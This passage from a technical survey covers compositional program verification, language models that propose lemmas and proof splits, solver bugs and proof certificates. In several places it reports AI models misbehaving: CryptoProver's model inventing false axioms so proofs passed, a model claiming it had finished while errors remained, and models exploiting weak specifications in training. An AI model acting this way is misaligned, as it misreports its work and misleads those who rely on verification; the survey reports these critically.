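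The plain implication "if the environment always satisfies *E*, the component always satisfies *M*" does not capture this timing, because a component could violate *M* first and still meet the specification if the environment violated *E* later. Abadi and Lamport's *Conjoining Specifications* therefore requires *M* to hold at least one step longer than *E*. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) includes time directly in the assumptions, so breaking the circle does not require choosing a fixed order for the components.

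Liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, need more care because no single step violates them. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) reviews several proof rules for them. Some exclude circular dependencies between guarantees about the future, and a rule by McMillan permits circular reasoning in a restricted form.

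### A model proposes the split

A language model can choose the split as long as its choice doesn't affect what counts as a proof. *SLED-IFV* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tried this on hardware designs. The goal was to prove that a secret inside a chip cannot affect anything an outsider can observe. The standard method runs two copies of the design with the same public inputs and possibly different secrets, and a solver tries to prove that the observable outputs always agree. Such proofs are slow because the solver has to reason about both copies at once and find, without guidance, what keeps their outputs the same.

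In one kind of split, the model picks a complicated module *M* and proposes a simple law *C* relating its inputs and outputs. The solver then has to prove two obligations:

- The real module *M* obeys *C*.
- The design keeps its secret when a stand-in replaces *M*, where the stand-in may produce any outputs that *C* allows.

The stand-in can do everything the real module *M* can do, so the two proofs together cover the original design. If the second proof fails, the design may still be safe, because the stand-in can also do things that *M* never does.

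In the other kind of split, the model proposes extra facts about the two copies, for example that their counters always agree. The solver has to prove these facts together with the original property, so a false one makes the proof fail.

A separate program, the controller, rejects proposals that add assumptions or alter the property. The model also has to supply tests of the set-up, including a version of the design with a deliberate leak that the solver has to find. If the model proposes a law, it must also supply a deliberately false version for the solver to refute. A bad proposal can therefore waste time but cannot get a leaky chip certified. The controller is part of the trusted base, because if it accepted a stand-in more restrictive than *C*, the solver would prove the property for a chip with fewer behaviours than the real one.

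Dai and colleagues tested nine designs, using Claude Opus 4.7 to make the proposals. Without a split, the solver failed to finish two of them, a small processor called Ibex and a small cipher, in 12 hours. With a split, it finished Ibex in 55.8 seconds. On the cipher, it still ran out of time with either kind of split alone, but when the model combined both, the solver proved the law in 0.8 seconds and the rest in 13.0 seconds. The largest speed-up among the other designs was from 1,224 seconds to about 2. These times exclude the model's work, which averaged about 25 seconds per pass, and most designs needed between one and four passes.

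In a separate test with a weaker model, six of nine first proposals led to accepted proofs. The other three targeted the wrong part of the design, and the model corrected all three after feedback from the solver. The nine benchmarks are a small sample, and the researchers built them themselves, so it is unclear how often the method would succeed elsewhere, but its soundness doesn't depend on its success rate.

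### Splitting by execution

Checkers can also divide a program's possible executions between them. Model checkers explore these executions automatically, but a conventional one gives no useful result if it runs out of time. In *Conditional Model Checking*, Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues (2011) propose that it instead return a condition under which the program meets its specification, as long as the program stays in states that satisfy that condition. A second checker then receives the condition's negation and examines only what the first did not cover.

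One of their examples is a program with two branches. The first branch counts to a million in a loop. The second multiplies 5 by 6 and asserts that the result is at least 5. A checker limited to linear arithmetic proves the assertion about the loop but cannot handle the multiplication. Another checker tracks exact values, so it can multiply, but it would have to go through the loop a million times. The linear checker returns the condition that the product is at least 5, and the other checker proves that condition, so together they verify a program that neither could have verified alone.

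For binary search, the length of the array gives a natural split. Inside the loop, `lo` and `hi` are at most *n* − 1. If *n* ≤ 2³⁰, their sum is at most 2³¹ − 2, which is one less than the largest signed 32-bit integer. For these arrays, unbounded and 32-bit arithmetic agree on every operation in the program, so a checker that uses unbounded integers can verify it. For longer arrays the second checker has to use 32-bit arithmetic. Writing *W* for the weakest precondition of the whole function under 32-bit arithmetic, the obligations are:

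- Short arrays: *Pre* ∧ *n* ≤ 2³⁰ ⇒ *W*.
- Long arrays: *Pre* ∧ *n* > 2³⁰ ⇒ *W*.
- Coverage: *Pre* ⇒ (*n* ≤ 2³⁰ ∨ *n* > 2³⁰).

Any permitted input satisfies *Pre*, so by the coverage obligation it falls into one of the two groups, and the proof for that group applies. More generally, if checkers verify the program under conditions *C*₁ to *C*ₘ, the coverage obligation is *Pre* ⇒ *C*₁ ∨ … ∨ *C*ₘ. The conditions may overlap but must leave no gaps. If the first checker had covered only *n* < 2³⁰, no checker would have verified arrays of exactly 2³⁰ elements.

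The boundary at 2³⁰ is exact. In an array of 2³⁰ + 1 different elements, a search for the last one reaches `lo` = `hi` = 2³⁰, and their sum is 2³¹, which is too large. The second checker would therefore reject the original midpoint calculation and accept the repaired one.

Beyer and colleagues describe a way to generate such conditions automatically. After each assignment, their tool adds the condition that the new value fits the machine's integer type. A proof over unbounded integers then holds on the condition that no overflow occurs, and another checker can look for overflows. The older model checkers SLAM and BLAST assumed that no overflow occurs but did not include this assumption in their results.

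The second checker skips whatever the first reports as covered, so if that report is wrong, some executions may go unchecked. *Verification Artifacts in Cooperative Verification* (2019), a survey of how verifiers share work, describes a safeguard in which a verifier can export a certificate, here a set of abstract states that together cover every state the program can reach. Another verifier can then check that the set is complete and safe.

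### What a bounded check leaves unproved

Bounded model checking examines only executions in which no loop makes more than *k* passes. Beyer and colleagues note that people often reject it as a verification technique for this reason, but they argue that the result is sound if the bound is stated as a condition.

*Viverra* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) applied the technique to C programs written by GPT-5.1. Given a task in ordinary language, the model writes a program and assertions about it. It then makes a reduced version, changing constants so that no loop needs more than five passes. Three configurations of two bounded model checkers, CBMC and ESBMC, check each assertion in the reduced version for up to 60 seconds. Viverra uses the first definite answer, so the extra checkers save time but do not confirm each other's results.

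If an assertion fails on its own, Viverra tries again with all the earlier assertions as assumptions. It orders the assertions by following the function calls from the start of the program, and each assertion can depend only on those before it, which prevents circular proofs. The assumptions may still be false, since an earlier assertion may have failed or timed out. Viverra therefore marks such results as conditional and traces them back to the unproved assertions.

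Across 17 tasks, the model wrote 514 assertions. The checkers verified 474 without assumptions and another 5 conditionally, leaving 35 unverified. One program for adding numbers accounted for 14 of the unverified assertions. Wu and colleagues found no bug in its logic and attributed the failures to approximations in the verification tool, which produced spurious counterexamples.

Even the 474 successes apply only to the reduced programs. The task for bubble sort, for example, allows up to 100 numbers. The program reads them in a loop, so a version limited to five passes can sort at most five. A similarly reduced binary search would never compute a sum above 8, so the checkers would accept the midpoint calculation that overflows for a billion elements. The checkers do report an error if a loop in the reduced program exceeds the bound, but nothing proves that the reduced program behaves like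 the one the user receives. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a property can hold for the reduced program and fail for the user's. They also warn that users may take a few verified assertions as evidence that the whole program is correct.

### What the interfaces leave out

De Moura argues in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* that two components can each pass their tests and still fail together, but if each has a proof against a shared specification, the composition is "guaranteed correct by construction". In a Lobsters discussion of the essay, one commenter calls this a mistake, saying that verified code often fails in production because two parts satisfy their own local properties but interact in a way that violates a global one. Another commenter wonders whether de Moura means a global specification that every component refers to.

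If each component is proved to meet its contract, the whole program is correct in everything its specification covers, provided somebody also proves that the contracts together imply the specification. But many contracts cover only return values, and a proof about return values doesn't show how the code will affect time, memory or other threads. Two components that each need 3 GB of memory may both meet their contracts and still crash a machine that has 4 GB.

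Locks, which give one thread at a time exclusive use of some data, cause a similar problem. Suppose one function takes lock A and then lock B, while another takes B and then A. Each gives the right answer whenever it finishes. But if they run at the same time, each can hold one lock and wait forever for the other.

De Moura himself gives the example of an encryption library that returns correct results but reveals part of the key through the time it takes. He says ruling this out requires specialised languages for reasoning about timing and memory layout. The first commenter refers to examples by Pamela Zave but doesn't describe any, so the thread supports the logical objection better than the claim that such failures are common.

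### From many verdicts to one

Obligations that are true separately remain true together, but a solver may be unable to prove them together. Wesselink and colleagues found this in Dafny, which by default groups several assertions into one query and so gives the solver more facts to process at once. Their proof of the Lengauer–Tarjan algorithm, which analyses paths through a graph, had 36 timeouts in its main routine. They removed these by hiding definitions the solver did not need and moving parts of the argument into separate lemmas. These changes also cut the routine's obligations from 644 to 271 and the solver's work by more than 90%.

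Checking assertions separately doesn't always reduce the solver's work. It cut the work on one algorithm from 113.2 million units to 5.2 million, but on Borůvka's algorithm the solver ran out of memory until the researchers hid some of the context.

These are failures of completeness. If every obligation has a proof for the same code and under the same assumptions, the program meets its specification, whether or not Dafny can repeat all the proofs in one run. Verifying the complete file, as the researchers did, still protects against somebody changing the code or overlooking an obligation between separate runs.

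A large number of obligations also gives an unreliable checker more opportunities to accept something false. Suppose a program has 1,000 obligations, and the checker wrongly accepts each with an independent probability of 1 in 10,000. The probability of at least one false acceptance is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095, or 9.5%

A thousand obligations is a realistic number. The proof of Edmonds' blossom algorithm in the Dafny study, including the library it uses, has more than 1,100. With 10,000 obligations the probability rises to 63%. Keeping it below 1% for 1,000 obligations would require an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 per obligation.

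The error rate here is hypothetical, and real errors are unlikely to be independent. A bug in a solver usually affects formulas of a particular kind, so false acceptances would tend to cluster. For the same average error rate, clustering makes a program less likely to contain any false acceptance. Without independence, the probability of at least one false acceptance among 1,000 obligations could be from 0.01%, if the errors always occur together, to 10%, if they never do. Neither figure applies if the program's author is malicious, because they can search for a formula that the checker gets wrong and write a program whose proof depends on it.

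## How language models divide proofs and fill in the pieces

Many proof obligations are too hard for a solver, or for a language model in a single attempt. Proving them requires lemmas, intermediate statements that are easier to prove and together imply the obligation. Human experts used to find these lemmas, but language models can now do much of this work in a loop with a checker.

### The loop

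Suppose the precondition of binary search requires only that neighbouring elements are in order, so that *a*[*i*] ≤ *a*[*i* + 1] throughout the array. The proof that the invariant survives when *a*[`mid`] < *x* needs more than this. It needs *a*[*k*] ≤ *a*[`mid`] for every *k* up to `mid`, which may be a million places away. Getting there takes induction, which solvers seldom attempt unprompted. The loop might run as follows:

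1. Propose: the model suggests the lemma that *a*[*i*] ≤ *a*[*j*] whenever 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *j* < *n*.
2. Check the split: the checker tries to prove the obligation with the lemma as an assumption.
3. Prove: the model writes a proof of the lemma, by induction on *j* − *i*.
4. Read the error: if the checker rejects the proof, it reports which step failed and what remained to prove.
5. Repair or split again: the model corrects the proof, or proposes smaller lemmas and starts the loop on each.
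6. Recheck: once every lemma has a proof, the checker runs on the whole program.

The model could instead have proposed that *a*[0] ≤ *a*[*j*] for every *j*, which is true but does not imply the obligation, so step 2 fails. Proposing that *a*[*i*] < *a*[*j*] whenever *i* < *j* would pass step 2, but the claim is false for the array [2, 2], so step 3 can never succeed. The model could also have restated the obligation, which passes step 2 but leaves the proof as hard as before. All three proposals waste time, but none would make the checker accept a wrong program.

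While a language model is filling in the pieces, placeholders stand in for missing proofs (`sorry` in Lean, `admit()` in Verus), and the checker accepts any statement with a placeholder. A lemma that still has one at the end is only an assumption, and a false assumption can make a wrong program pass.

In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) took curve25519-dalek, a library that already had a proof in Verus, and replaced every proof with a placeholder, which left 1,178 open obligations. An early version of their system, CryptoProver, reported success on 97.1% of the library's obligations. An audit then found that 11 of the proofs rested on axioms the model had invented, and 10 of those axioms were false. Five other proofs worked in their own module but broke proofs elsewhere, which the system missed because it checked one module at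 a time. Later versions automatically reject new axioms and recheck the affected modules.

### Four ways to choose the pieces

One way to divide a proof is to follow the structure of the program. *Dissect-and-Restore* (Wang, Scazzariello and colleagues, 2025) presents Prometheus, which temporarily rewrites a complicated program as several simpler parts, verifies those, and recombines the results into a proof of the original. Nested loops are a typical target. Selection sort, for example, has an inner loop that finds the smallest remaining element and an outer loop that moves it into place. If the inner loop becomes a separate function with its own contract, the proof of the outer loop can use the contract and ignore the inner loop's invariant. The final check still has to cover the original program, in case the rewriting changed the program's behavior.

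Prometheus verified 86% of the tasks in the researchers' own dataset, compared with 68% for the baseline. The gain was larger for more complex specifications, where the success rate rose from 30% to 69%. On complex programs, the rate rose from 25% to 87% when the system also used proof outlines, which may account for some of the gain.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, give each proposed split a score. The score is zero unless Lean accepts a proof of the goal *G* from the lemmas *L*₁ to *L*ₖ and random testing finds no counterexample to any lemma. The tests would probably catch the false lemma about [2, 2] before the model spent any time on proving it. If the split passes both checks, the score measures how much simpler the lemmas are than the goal. The difficulty *d* of a statement is the number of logical and program operators in it, and the score is:

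*S* = max(1 − *d̄*/*d*(*G*), 0), where *d̄* = *T* · ln(exp(*d*(*L*₁)/*T*) + … + exp(*d*(*L*ₖ)/*T*))

The quantity *d̄* is slightly above the difficulty of the hardest lemma, and the constant *T* determines by how much. Li and colleagues illustrate the measure with a function that finds the one element that occurs only once in a list where every other element occurs twice. The goal contains 18 operators. One lemma, with 7 operators, covers the unique element, and another, with 8, covers the rest. With *T* = 1, *d̄* is about 8.3 and the score is about 0.54. A lemma that restated the goal would also have 18 operators, so the score would be zero.

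Counting operators is a crude way to measure difficulty. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, takes only a few operators to state but has remained unproved since 1742. But the count is quick to compute, and Li and colleagues used the score to train their model and to rank its proposals during the search.

Their model, which has only 8 billion parameters, solved 68.8% of the 189 tasks in VERINA, a benchmark of introductory programming exercises, 54.0% of the 161 in Clever and 62.3% of the 77 classical algorithms in AlgoVeri. Overall it solved 62.0%, against about 24% for the strongest of the other models. The others had 128 attempts per task. Most wrote a whole proof at each attempt, but one, BFS-Prover, built its proofs step by step with a tree search. As the researchers note, the systems used different amounts of computation, so the comparison cannot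 show how much of the gain came from splitting proofs into pieces. The general-purpose models tested, such as GPT-5.2-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, also have stronger successors, so these scores reflect the models available in early 2026.

Systems can also build a proof from the working parts of failed ones. *Cobblestone* (Kasibatla, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) does this in Rocq, which the paper calls by its former name, Coq. It first tries CoqHammer, a tool that passes goals to automatic solvers. If that fails, a language model writes complete proofs. Cobblestone runs each one in a mode that puts a placeholder wherever a step fails and carries on, which reveals the parts that work. It keeps those parts and repeats the whole procedure on each remaining gap.

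One of their examples is a lemma about graphs: if *i* is a neighbour of *j*, then the graph's table has an entry for *j* that contains *i*. CoqHammer could not prove it. The model's proof was wrong, but it made a useful start by naming the set of *j*'s neighbours as the entry. That left two facts to prove, that the table holds this set for *j* and that *i* belongs to the set. CoqHammer proved the second unaided. For the first, the model wrote another faulty proof, and CoqHammer replaced the step that failed.

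Cobblestone proved 48% of a sample from CoqGym, a collection of open-source Rocq projects, and 38% of a sample from a newer project, coq-wigderson. CoqHammer alone proved 30% and 27%, and a language model that reasoned step by step but did not split the proof proved 25% and 19%. Kasibatla and colleagues also gave PALM, an earlier tool based on language models, enough runs to use as much text as Cobblestone. Cobblestone did better on three of the four benchmarks, and on CoqGym the two tools tended to prove different theorems. When people also supplied proof structures and relevant lemmas, the combined results rose to 58% and 55%.

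Tan built a recursive system for Lean. It splits a task into subgoals, splits those again if necessary, and sends failed proofs to a reviser along with the checker's messages. A separate evaluator stops attempts that are making no progress. With the same underlying model, the full system solved 69.2% of a pilot set from the VeriCoding benchmark, compared with 46.2% for plain repair. These percentages match 9 and 6 successes out of 13, so the pilot set may have been very small. On VERINA, splitting and revision solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks. Results were weak on Dalek-Bench, a set of Lean tasks that Tan derived from a project to verify curve25519-dalek.

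| System | Where the pieces come from | Benchmark | Baseline | System's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | Parts of a temporarily rewritten program | The researchers' own dataset | 68% | 86% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Lemmas ranked by score | 427 tasks from VERINA, Clever and AlgoVeri | About 24% (best other model) | 62.0% |
| Cobblestone | Gaps in failed proofs | Samples from CoqGym and coq-wigderson | 30% and 27% (CoqHammer) | 48% and 38% |
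| Tan's system | Subgoals, split recursively | VeriCoding pilot set | 46.2% (plain repair) | 69.2% |

The systems in the table were tested on different tasks and with different models, so their results can't be used to rank them. The best evidence that splitting proofs helps in itself comes from Tan's experiment, which kept the model fixed, and from Cobblestone's comparison with PALM, which kept the amount of text equal.

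Models can also learn from the checker's messages during training. Tan trained open models on Dafny tasks, using the verifier's verdict as the reward and giving the models several rounds of feedback per task. After he removed tasks with weak specifications, which models had learned to exploit, training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

### Whole repositories

In a large project, much of the difficulty is finding the definitions and lemmas relevant to a goal, which may be undocumented and several files away. *KVERUS* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Verus that follows references outwards from the target function, up to three steps, and gives the model only what it finds there. The system also writes a plain-language description of each undocumented lemma so that it can search for lemmas by meaning. On three benchmarks whose tasks depend on several files, KVerus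 succeeded on 51.0% of tasks, compared with 4.5% for a model that was only prompted repeatedly. On single-file tasks, it succeeded on 80.2%, compared with 56.9% for an earlier system, AutoVerus.

Liu and colleagues then used KVerus on CortenMM, the module that manages memory in Asterinas, an operating system kernel written in Rust. KVerus produced 1,387 lines of proof, about a fifth of the module's total, and verified 23 functions that had no proof before. The Asterinas developers reviewed and accepted the work. People still had to correct some wrong specifications and tidy some of the proofs. They also have to keep the proofs working as Verus changes, and the project had to adapt to such changes eight times in six months.

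Sun and colleagues used CryptoProver, running on Claude Fable 5, to verify curve25519-dalek, a library that does elliptic-curve arithmetic for Signal and other software. In 11.4 hours and for $466.99, CryptoProver wrote the proofs and all the internal specifications between the library's public contracts and a set of trusted basic facts. The public contracts stayed fixed, so a poor internal specification could not weaken the final claim. In one case the model corrected one of its own internal specifications after a machine-checked counterexample showed that it was false. Inc. Russia, whose figures come from Sun and colleagues, reports that the same task had taken three specialists five months, but it wrongly says the tool verified Signal's protocol.

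The researchers warn against comparing the 11.4 hours directly with the five months. The five months are calendar time, not hours worked, and the 11.4 hours exclude preparing the contracts, the trusted facts, the list of targets and the order in which to prove them. The researchers also tuned the system on this same library, in a campaign that cost $1,452. Sun and one co-author list the verification start-up &Truth among their affiliations, so they have a commercial interest in the result. The contracts do not cover the security of the cryptography or leaks through running time.

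Two further runs help show what made the difference. Without CryptoProver's tools and checks, the same model on the same task stopped after 7.42 hours and $1,117.17 and reported that it had finished, but five compiler errors and two verification errors remained. The last checks it had completed covered single modules, and it stopped while the check of the whole library was still running. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, finished the task with CryptoProver in 62.3 hours for $856.55. Both models got stuck on the same obligation, and splitting the proof helped where giving the solver more time had not.

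Google DeepMind used AlphaProof Code to work on a proof of Signal's encryption protocol. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the team set up separate agents to write specifications, write proofs and coordinate the work. The agents first described the processor's instructions, registers and memory in Lean. They then wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million to connect that reasoning to the individual instructions of the compiled library.

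The work took four weeks. ETV Bharat reports that human experts reviewed every specification and that the agents flagged about 1% of the code base for people to recheck. DeepMind benefited from earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation and has not disclosed what the run cost, according to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*. The proof takes the low-level cryptographic components as given and represents them by contracts (Libnanews' *Signal*). The curve25519-dalek library belongs to that layer, so the two projects cover different parts of Signal's software. Chaudhuri, one of the DeepMind researchers, said there is "a long distance to go" before the method scales to all software (The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*).

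### What the proofs cost

The machine costs of proving a single theorem are small. An average Cobblestone run costs $1.25. If runs on CoqGym cost the same, each proved theorem costs about $2.60 at a 48% success rate, including the failed runs. Sun and colleagues also spent $4.14 to verify an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher that had no earlier proof, after people had written its specification.

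Supervising coding agents can cost more than the computation they use. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote and verified cryptographic software in SPARK, including FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Supervising the agents on FrodoKEM took about six hours, while a junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable implementation and proof. The ratio is 40 to 1, or about 20 to 1 after counting review and the time spent preparing the agents. The proof shows only that the code is free of run-time errors such as overflow.

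| Work | Machine cost | Time | Human effort for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Cobblestone run | $1.25 | 14.7 minutes | Not given |
| ChaCha20 in Verus | $4.14 | 15 minutes | No earlier proof |
| curve25519-dalek in Verus, Claude Fable 5 | $466.99 | 11.4 hours | Five months, three people |
| curve25519-dalek in Verus, Claude Opus 4.8 | $856.55 | 62.3 hours | Five months, three people |
| FrodoKEM in SPARK, run-time errors only | Not given | About 6 hours of supervision | About six weeks, one person |

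Apart from Cobblestone's average, these figures all come from successes that researchers chose to report. They show that such prices are possible, but a project that starts without good contracts will probably pay more.

### How many attempts to expect

*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how long such a loop will run. It treats verification as four stages in a fixed order: writing the code, compiling it, finding the invariants and satisfying the solver. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ. The language model moves to the next stage after a success and tries the same stage again after a failure.

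The number of attempts at one stage then follows a geometric distribution. The first success comes on attempt *k* with probability (1 − δ)ᵏ⁻¹δ, and the average number of attempts is 1/δ. Four stages take 4/δ attempts on average, which is 8 when δ = 0.5 and 40 when δ = 0.1. The average is lower if some stages have a higher success probability. The loop eventually finishes with probability 1 for any δ above zero.

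The mathematics is correct, but the formula is useful only if δ stays above some minimum in practice. Dantas and colleagues report that more than 90,000 trials agreed with the formula. These trials were simulations that drew the number of attempts from the same geometric distribution that the formula assumes, so they confirm the arithmetic but provide no evidence about real models.

In the Goedel-Code-Prover results, the strongest of the other models failed on about 76% of the tasks after 128 attempts. As a rough comparison, if each attempt at a task had an independent 5% chance of success, all 128 would fail only about 0.14% of the time (0.95¹²⁸). The model's chance per attempt must therefore have been far below 5% on most tasks, and it may have been zero.

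The chance of proving a false lemma is zero. After the audit of curve25519-dalek, Sun and colleagues told their system to prove the 11 invented axioms as ordinary lemmas. Ten of the axioms were false, and the system proved none of the 11 in 34 rounds. The same model then started afresh, worked out corrected versions of all 11 and proved them in 4 rounds. The chance of success depended on what the model was trying to prove, and perhaps also on what had accumulated in its session. The researchers traced the invented axioms to long sessions in which the model kept rereading its own earlier work. Repeated attempts in one session are therefore not independent, although the formula assumes they are.

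Averaging δ across tasks can also make the estimated number of attempts too low. Suppose δ is 0.5 for half of the programs and 0.01 for the other half. The average δ is 0.255, which gives an estimate of about 16 attempts per program. But the easy programs need 8 attempts on average and the hard ones need 400, so the true average is 204.

The model also doesn't allow a return to an earlier stage, although a solver's counterexample often means the code itself is wrong. If every failure sent the work back to the beginning, finishing would require four successes in a row, which at δ = 0.5 would take 30 attempts on average instead of 8.

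Dantas and colleagues recommend monitoring the success rate and resetting the model's context when it falls. Resetting may help when the context is cluttered, but not when the lemma is false. CryptoProver therefore also lets the model flag a lemma as false or too complicated. If a machine-checked counterexample confirms that the lemma is false, the system ends the attempt. If the lemma is too complicated, the system gives a later attempt a larger budget and instructions to split the lemma.

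## Solvers, proof certificates and small proof kernels

A solver or a kernel has to accept each piece of a proof, however the author divides it. Solvers find proofs automatically, but they are large programs and sometimes wrong. Kernels are small but need a finished proof to check. To combine the two approaches, a solver can find a proof and record its reasoning in a proof certificate, which a much simpler program then checks.

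### What a solver's answer means

One obligation for binary search is that the midpoint is a valid array index. Writing *m* for the midpoint, this means that for all integers `lo`, `hi` and *n*:

0 ≤ `lo` ∧ `lo` ≤ `hi` ∧ `hi` ≤ *n* − 1 ⇒ 0 ≤ *m* ∧ *m* < *n*

An SMT solver doesn't prove this directly. It negates the obligation and searches for a counterexample, meaning numbers for which the assumptions hold and the conclusion fails. Since *m* is half of `lo` + `hi` without the remainder, such numbers would have to satisfy all of these constraints:

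- 0 ≤ `lo`, `lo` ≤ `hi` and `hi` ≤ *n* − 1
- 2*m* ≤ `lo` + `hi` ≤ 2*m* + 1
- *m* < 0 or *m* ≥ *n*

The solver contains a SAT solver, which handles only true-or-false variables, and an arithmetic solver. The SAT solver treats each inequality as one such variable and decides which side of the "or" to try. The arithmetic solver then checks whether the chosen inequalities can all be true together. Suppose the SAT solver tries *m* < 0. Then 2*m* + 1 is at most −1, so `lo` + `hi` is negative, although neither number is negative. The arithmetic solver reports the conflict, and the SAT solver adds a rule that excludes this combination. It then tries *m* ≥ *n*. Now `lo` + `hi` is at least 2*n*, but each number is at most *n* − 1, so their sum is at most 2*n* − 2. Both sides of the "or" lead to contradictions, so the solver answers "unsatisfiable", which proves the obligation.

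| Answer | Meaning for the obligation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable | No counterexample exists, so the obligation is true | The midpoint over unbounded integers |
| Satisfiable, with a model | The obligation is false, and the model is a counterexample | The midpoint with 32-bit wraparound: `lo` = 1,500,000,000 and `hi` = 2,000,000,000 give a negative *m* |
| Unknown, or a timeout | Nothing follows | Any obligation too hard for the solver in the time allowed |

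Solvers for harder kinds of arithmetic can return weaker results. *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses several solvers to check claims about the stability of control systems. One of them, dReal, handles nonlinear formulas over the real numbers and may return "δ-sat", which means only that a slightly relaxed version of the formula has a solution. The original obligation may still be true.

### Wrong answers from solvers

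When a solver answers "satisfiable", it supplies values that anyone can check by substituting them into the formula. Code is accepted when the solver answers "unsatisfiable", and Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that this answer comes with nothing to inspect. Anyone who relies on it has to trust the whole solver. Philipp refers to a record of dozens of soundness bugs in Z3, the solver that Dafny and Verus use.

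Researchers have found many solver bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. A solver fuzzer gives two solvers the same formula and looks for a crash or a disagreement. If one solver answers "satisfiable" and the other "unsatisfiable", researchers can usually find the error by checking the model, which is the set of values the first solver returned for the formula's variables. If the formula is true for those values, the solver that answered "unsatisfiable" is wrong.

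Earlier fuzzers mostly altered existing formulas. OpFuzz, for example, changes their operators, and HistFuzz reuses formulas that triggered past bugs. These methods had trouble keeping up with new solver features, so in *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4 read the solvers' documentation and write programs that generate pieces of formulas. Their fuzzer inserted these pieces into the skeletons of older formulas. From about ten million test formulas, they reported 45 bugs in Z3 and cvc5, another widely used solver. The developers confirmed 43 and fixed 40. Most caused crashes, six produced models that did not satisfy the formula, and four were soundness bugs. Three of the Z3 bugs were more than six years old, but most bugs affected only development versions.

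Fuzzers are designed to produce strange formulas, so four soundness bugs in ten million formulas is not an error rate for program verification. The count also includes contradictory answers in both directions, and a false "satisfiable" cannot get a wrong program accepted. But fuzzing also misses bugs. Comparing two solvers cannot reveal a mistake that both make, and in most measurements from day-long runs, the fuzzer reached less than half of the solvers' code.

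Philipp has since found that Z3, the answer-set solver clasp and two solvers for fixed-width integers could each report "unsatisfiable" for a formula that has a solution. Another solver produced valid proofs, but for a different problem from the one it was given. These are one researcher's own reports in a preprint. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes similar problems in other kinds of verification tools. It reports that fuzzing led to fifty bug fixes in Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs, and exposed soundness bugs in commercial tools that chip designers use to confirm that a circuit matches its C description.

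### Certificates for true-or-false formulas

A solver can make an "unsatisfiable" answer checkable by writing down a proof. The simplest case is a formula with only true-or-false variables. SAT solvers take the formula as a list of clauses that must all be true at once, where each clause is a set of alternatives joined by "or". A proof adds clauses that follow from the earlier ones until it reaches the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so cannot be true.

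The classical rule for adding a clause is resolution. As Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, state it, *C* ∨ *L* and *D* ∨ ¬*L* together imply *C* ∨ *D*. If *L* is false then *C* must hold, and if *L* is true then *D* must hold. Philipp gives an example with two variables and four clauses that between them exclude every combination of values. Resolution refutes it in three steps:

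| Line | Clause | Where it comes from | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* ∨ *y* | Input | Appears in the formula |
| 2 | *x* ∨ ¬*y* | Input | Appears in the formula |
| 3 | ¬*x* ∨ *y* | Input | Appears in the formula |
| 4 | ¬*x* ∨ ¬*y* | Input | Appears in the formula |
| 5 | *x* | Lines 1 and 2 | *y* and ¬*y* cancel, leaving *x* |
| 6 | ¬*x* | Lines 3 and 4 | *y* and ¬*y* cancel, leaving ¬*x* |
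| 7 | Empty | Lines 5 and 6 | *x* and ¬*x* cancel, leaving nothing |

Modern solvers use a format that combines several resolutions into one step. To check that *x* follows from lines 1 and 2, the checker assumes that *x* is false. Line 1 then makes *y* true, which makes line 2 false, so the assumption was wrong. The checker derives the empty clause from lines 5, 3 and 4 in the same way. Line 5 makes *x* true, line 3 then makes *y* true, and this makes line 4 false. This proof has two steps instead of three.

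A proof in DRAT, a common format, gives only the new clauses, so the checker has to search for the earlier clauses that justify each one. An LRAT proof also lists those earlier clauses in the order in which to use them, so its checker doesn't have to search and is simple enough to prove correct. Both formats also allow steps that add clauses that don't follow from the earlier ones, as long as adding them can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

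Philipp's LRAT checker comes with a proof that, if the checker accepts, the bytes of the input file describe a formula that no assignment makes true. This guarantee covers reading the file as well as checking the steps. On proofs of up to 4.6 GB, the checker took about as long on one processor thread as lrat-trim, a fast unverified checker, and 38% as long on eight threads.

Certificates move trust from the solver to the checker, and checkers have bugs too. Philipp found soundness defects in three of them, including the widely used drat-trim. Even a verified checker can fail in the parts its proof doesn't cover. In one test, Philipp's own checker still passed verification with two exit calls swapped, although it then printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof. He later extended the proof to cover which verdict the checker prints.

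### Certificates for arithmetic and other theories

A certificate for an SMT solver has more to justify. The solver rewrites the formula before it starts, replaces general statements with particular instances, and uses facts about arithmetic, arrays and other theories. For linear arithmetic, the certificate can be a list of multipliers. For the midpoint, the solver has to show that *m* ≥ *n* contradicts the other constraints. Each of them can be written as an expression that is at least zero:

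| Constraint | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *m* − *n* ≥ 0 | 2 | 2*m* − 2*n* |
| `lo` + `hi` − 2*m* ≥ 0 | 1 | `lo` + `hi` − 2*m* |
| `hi` − `lo` ≥ 0 | 1 | `hi` − `lo` |
| *n* − 1 − `hi` ≥ 0 | 2 | 2*n* − 2 − 2`hi` |

Adding the results cancels every variable and leaves −2. But a sum of nonnegative numbers can't be −2, so the constraints contradict each other. Finding the multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. A similar list refutes *m* < 0.

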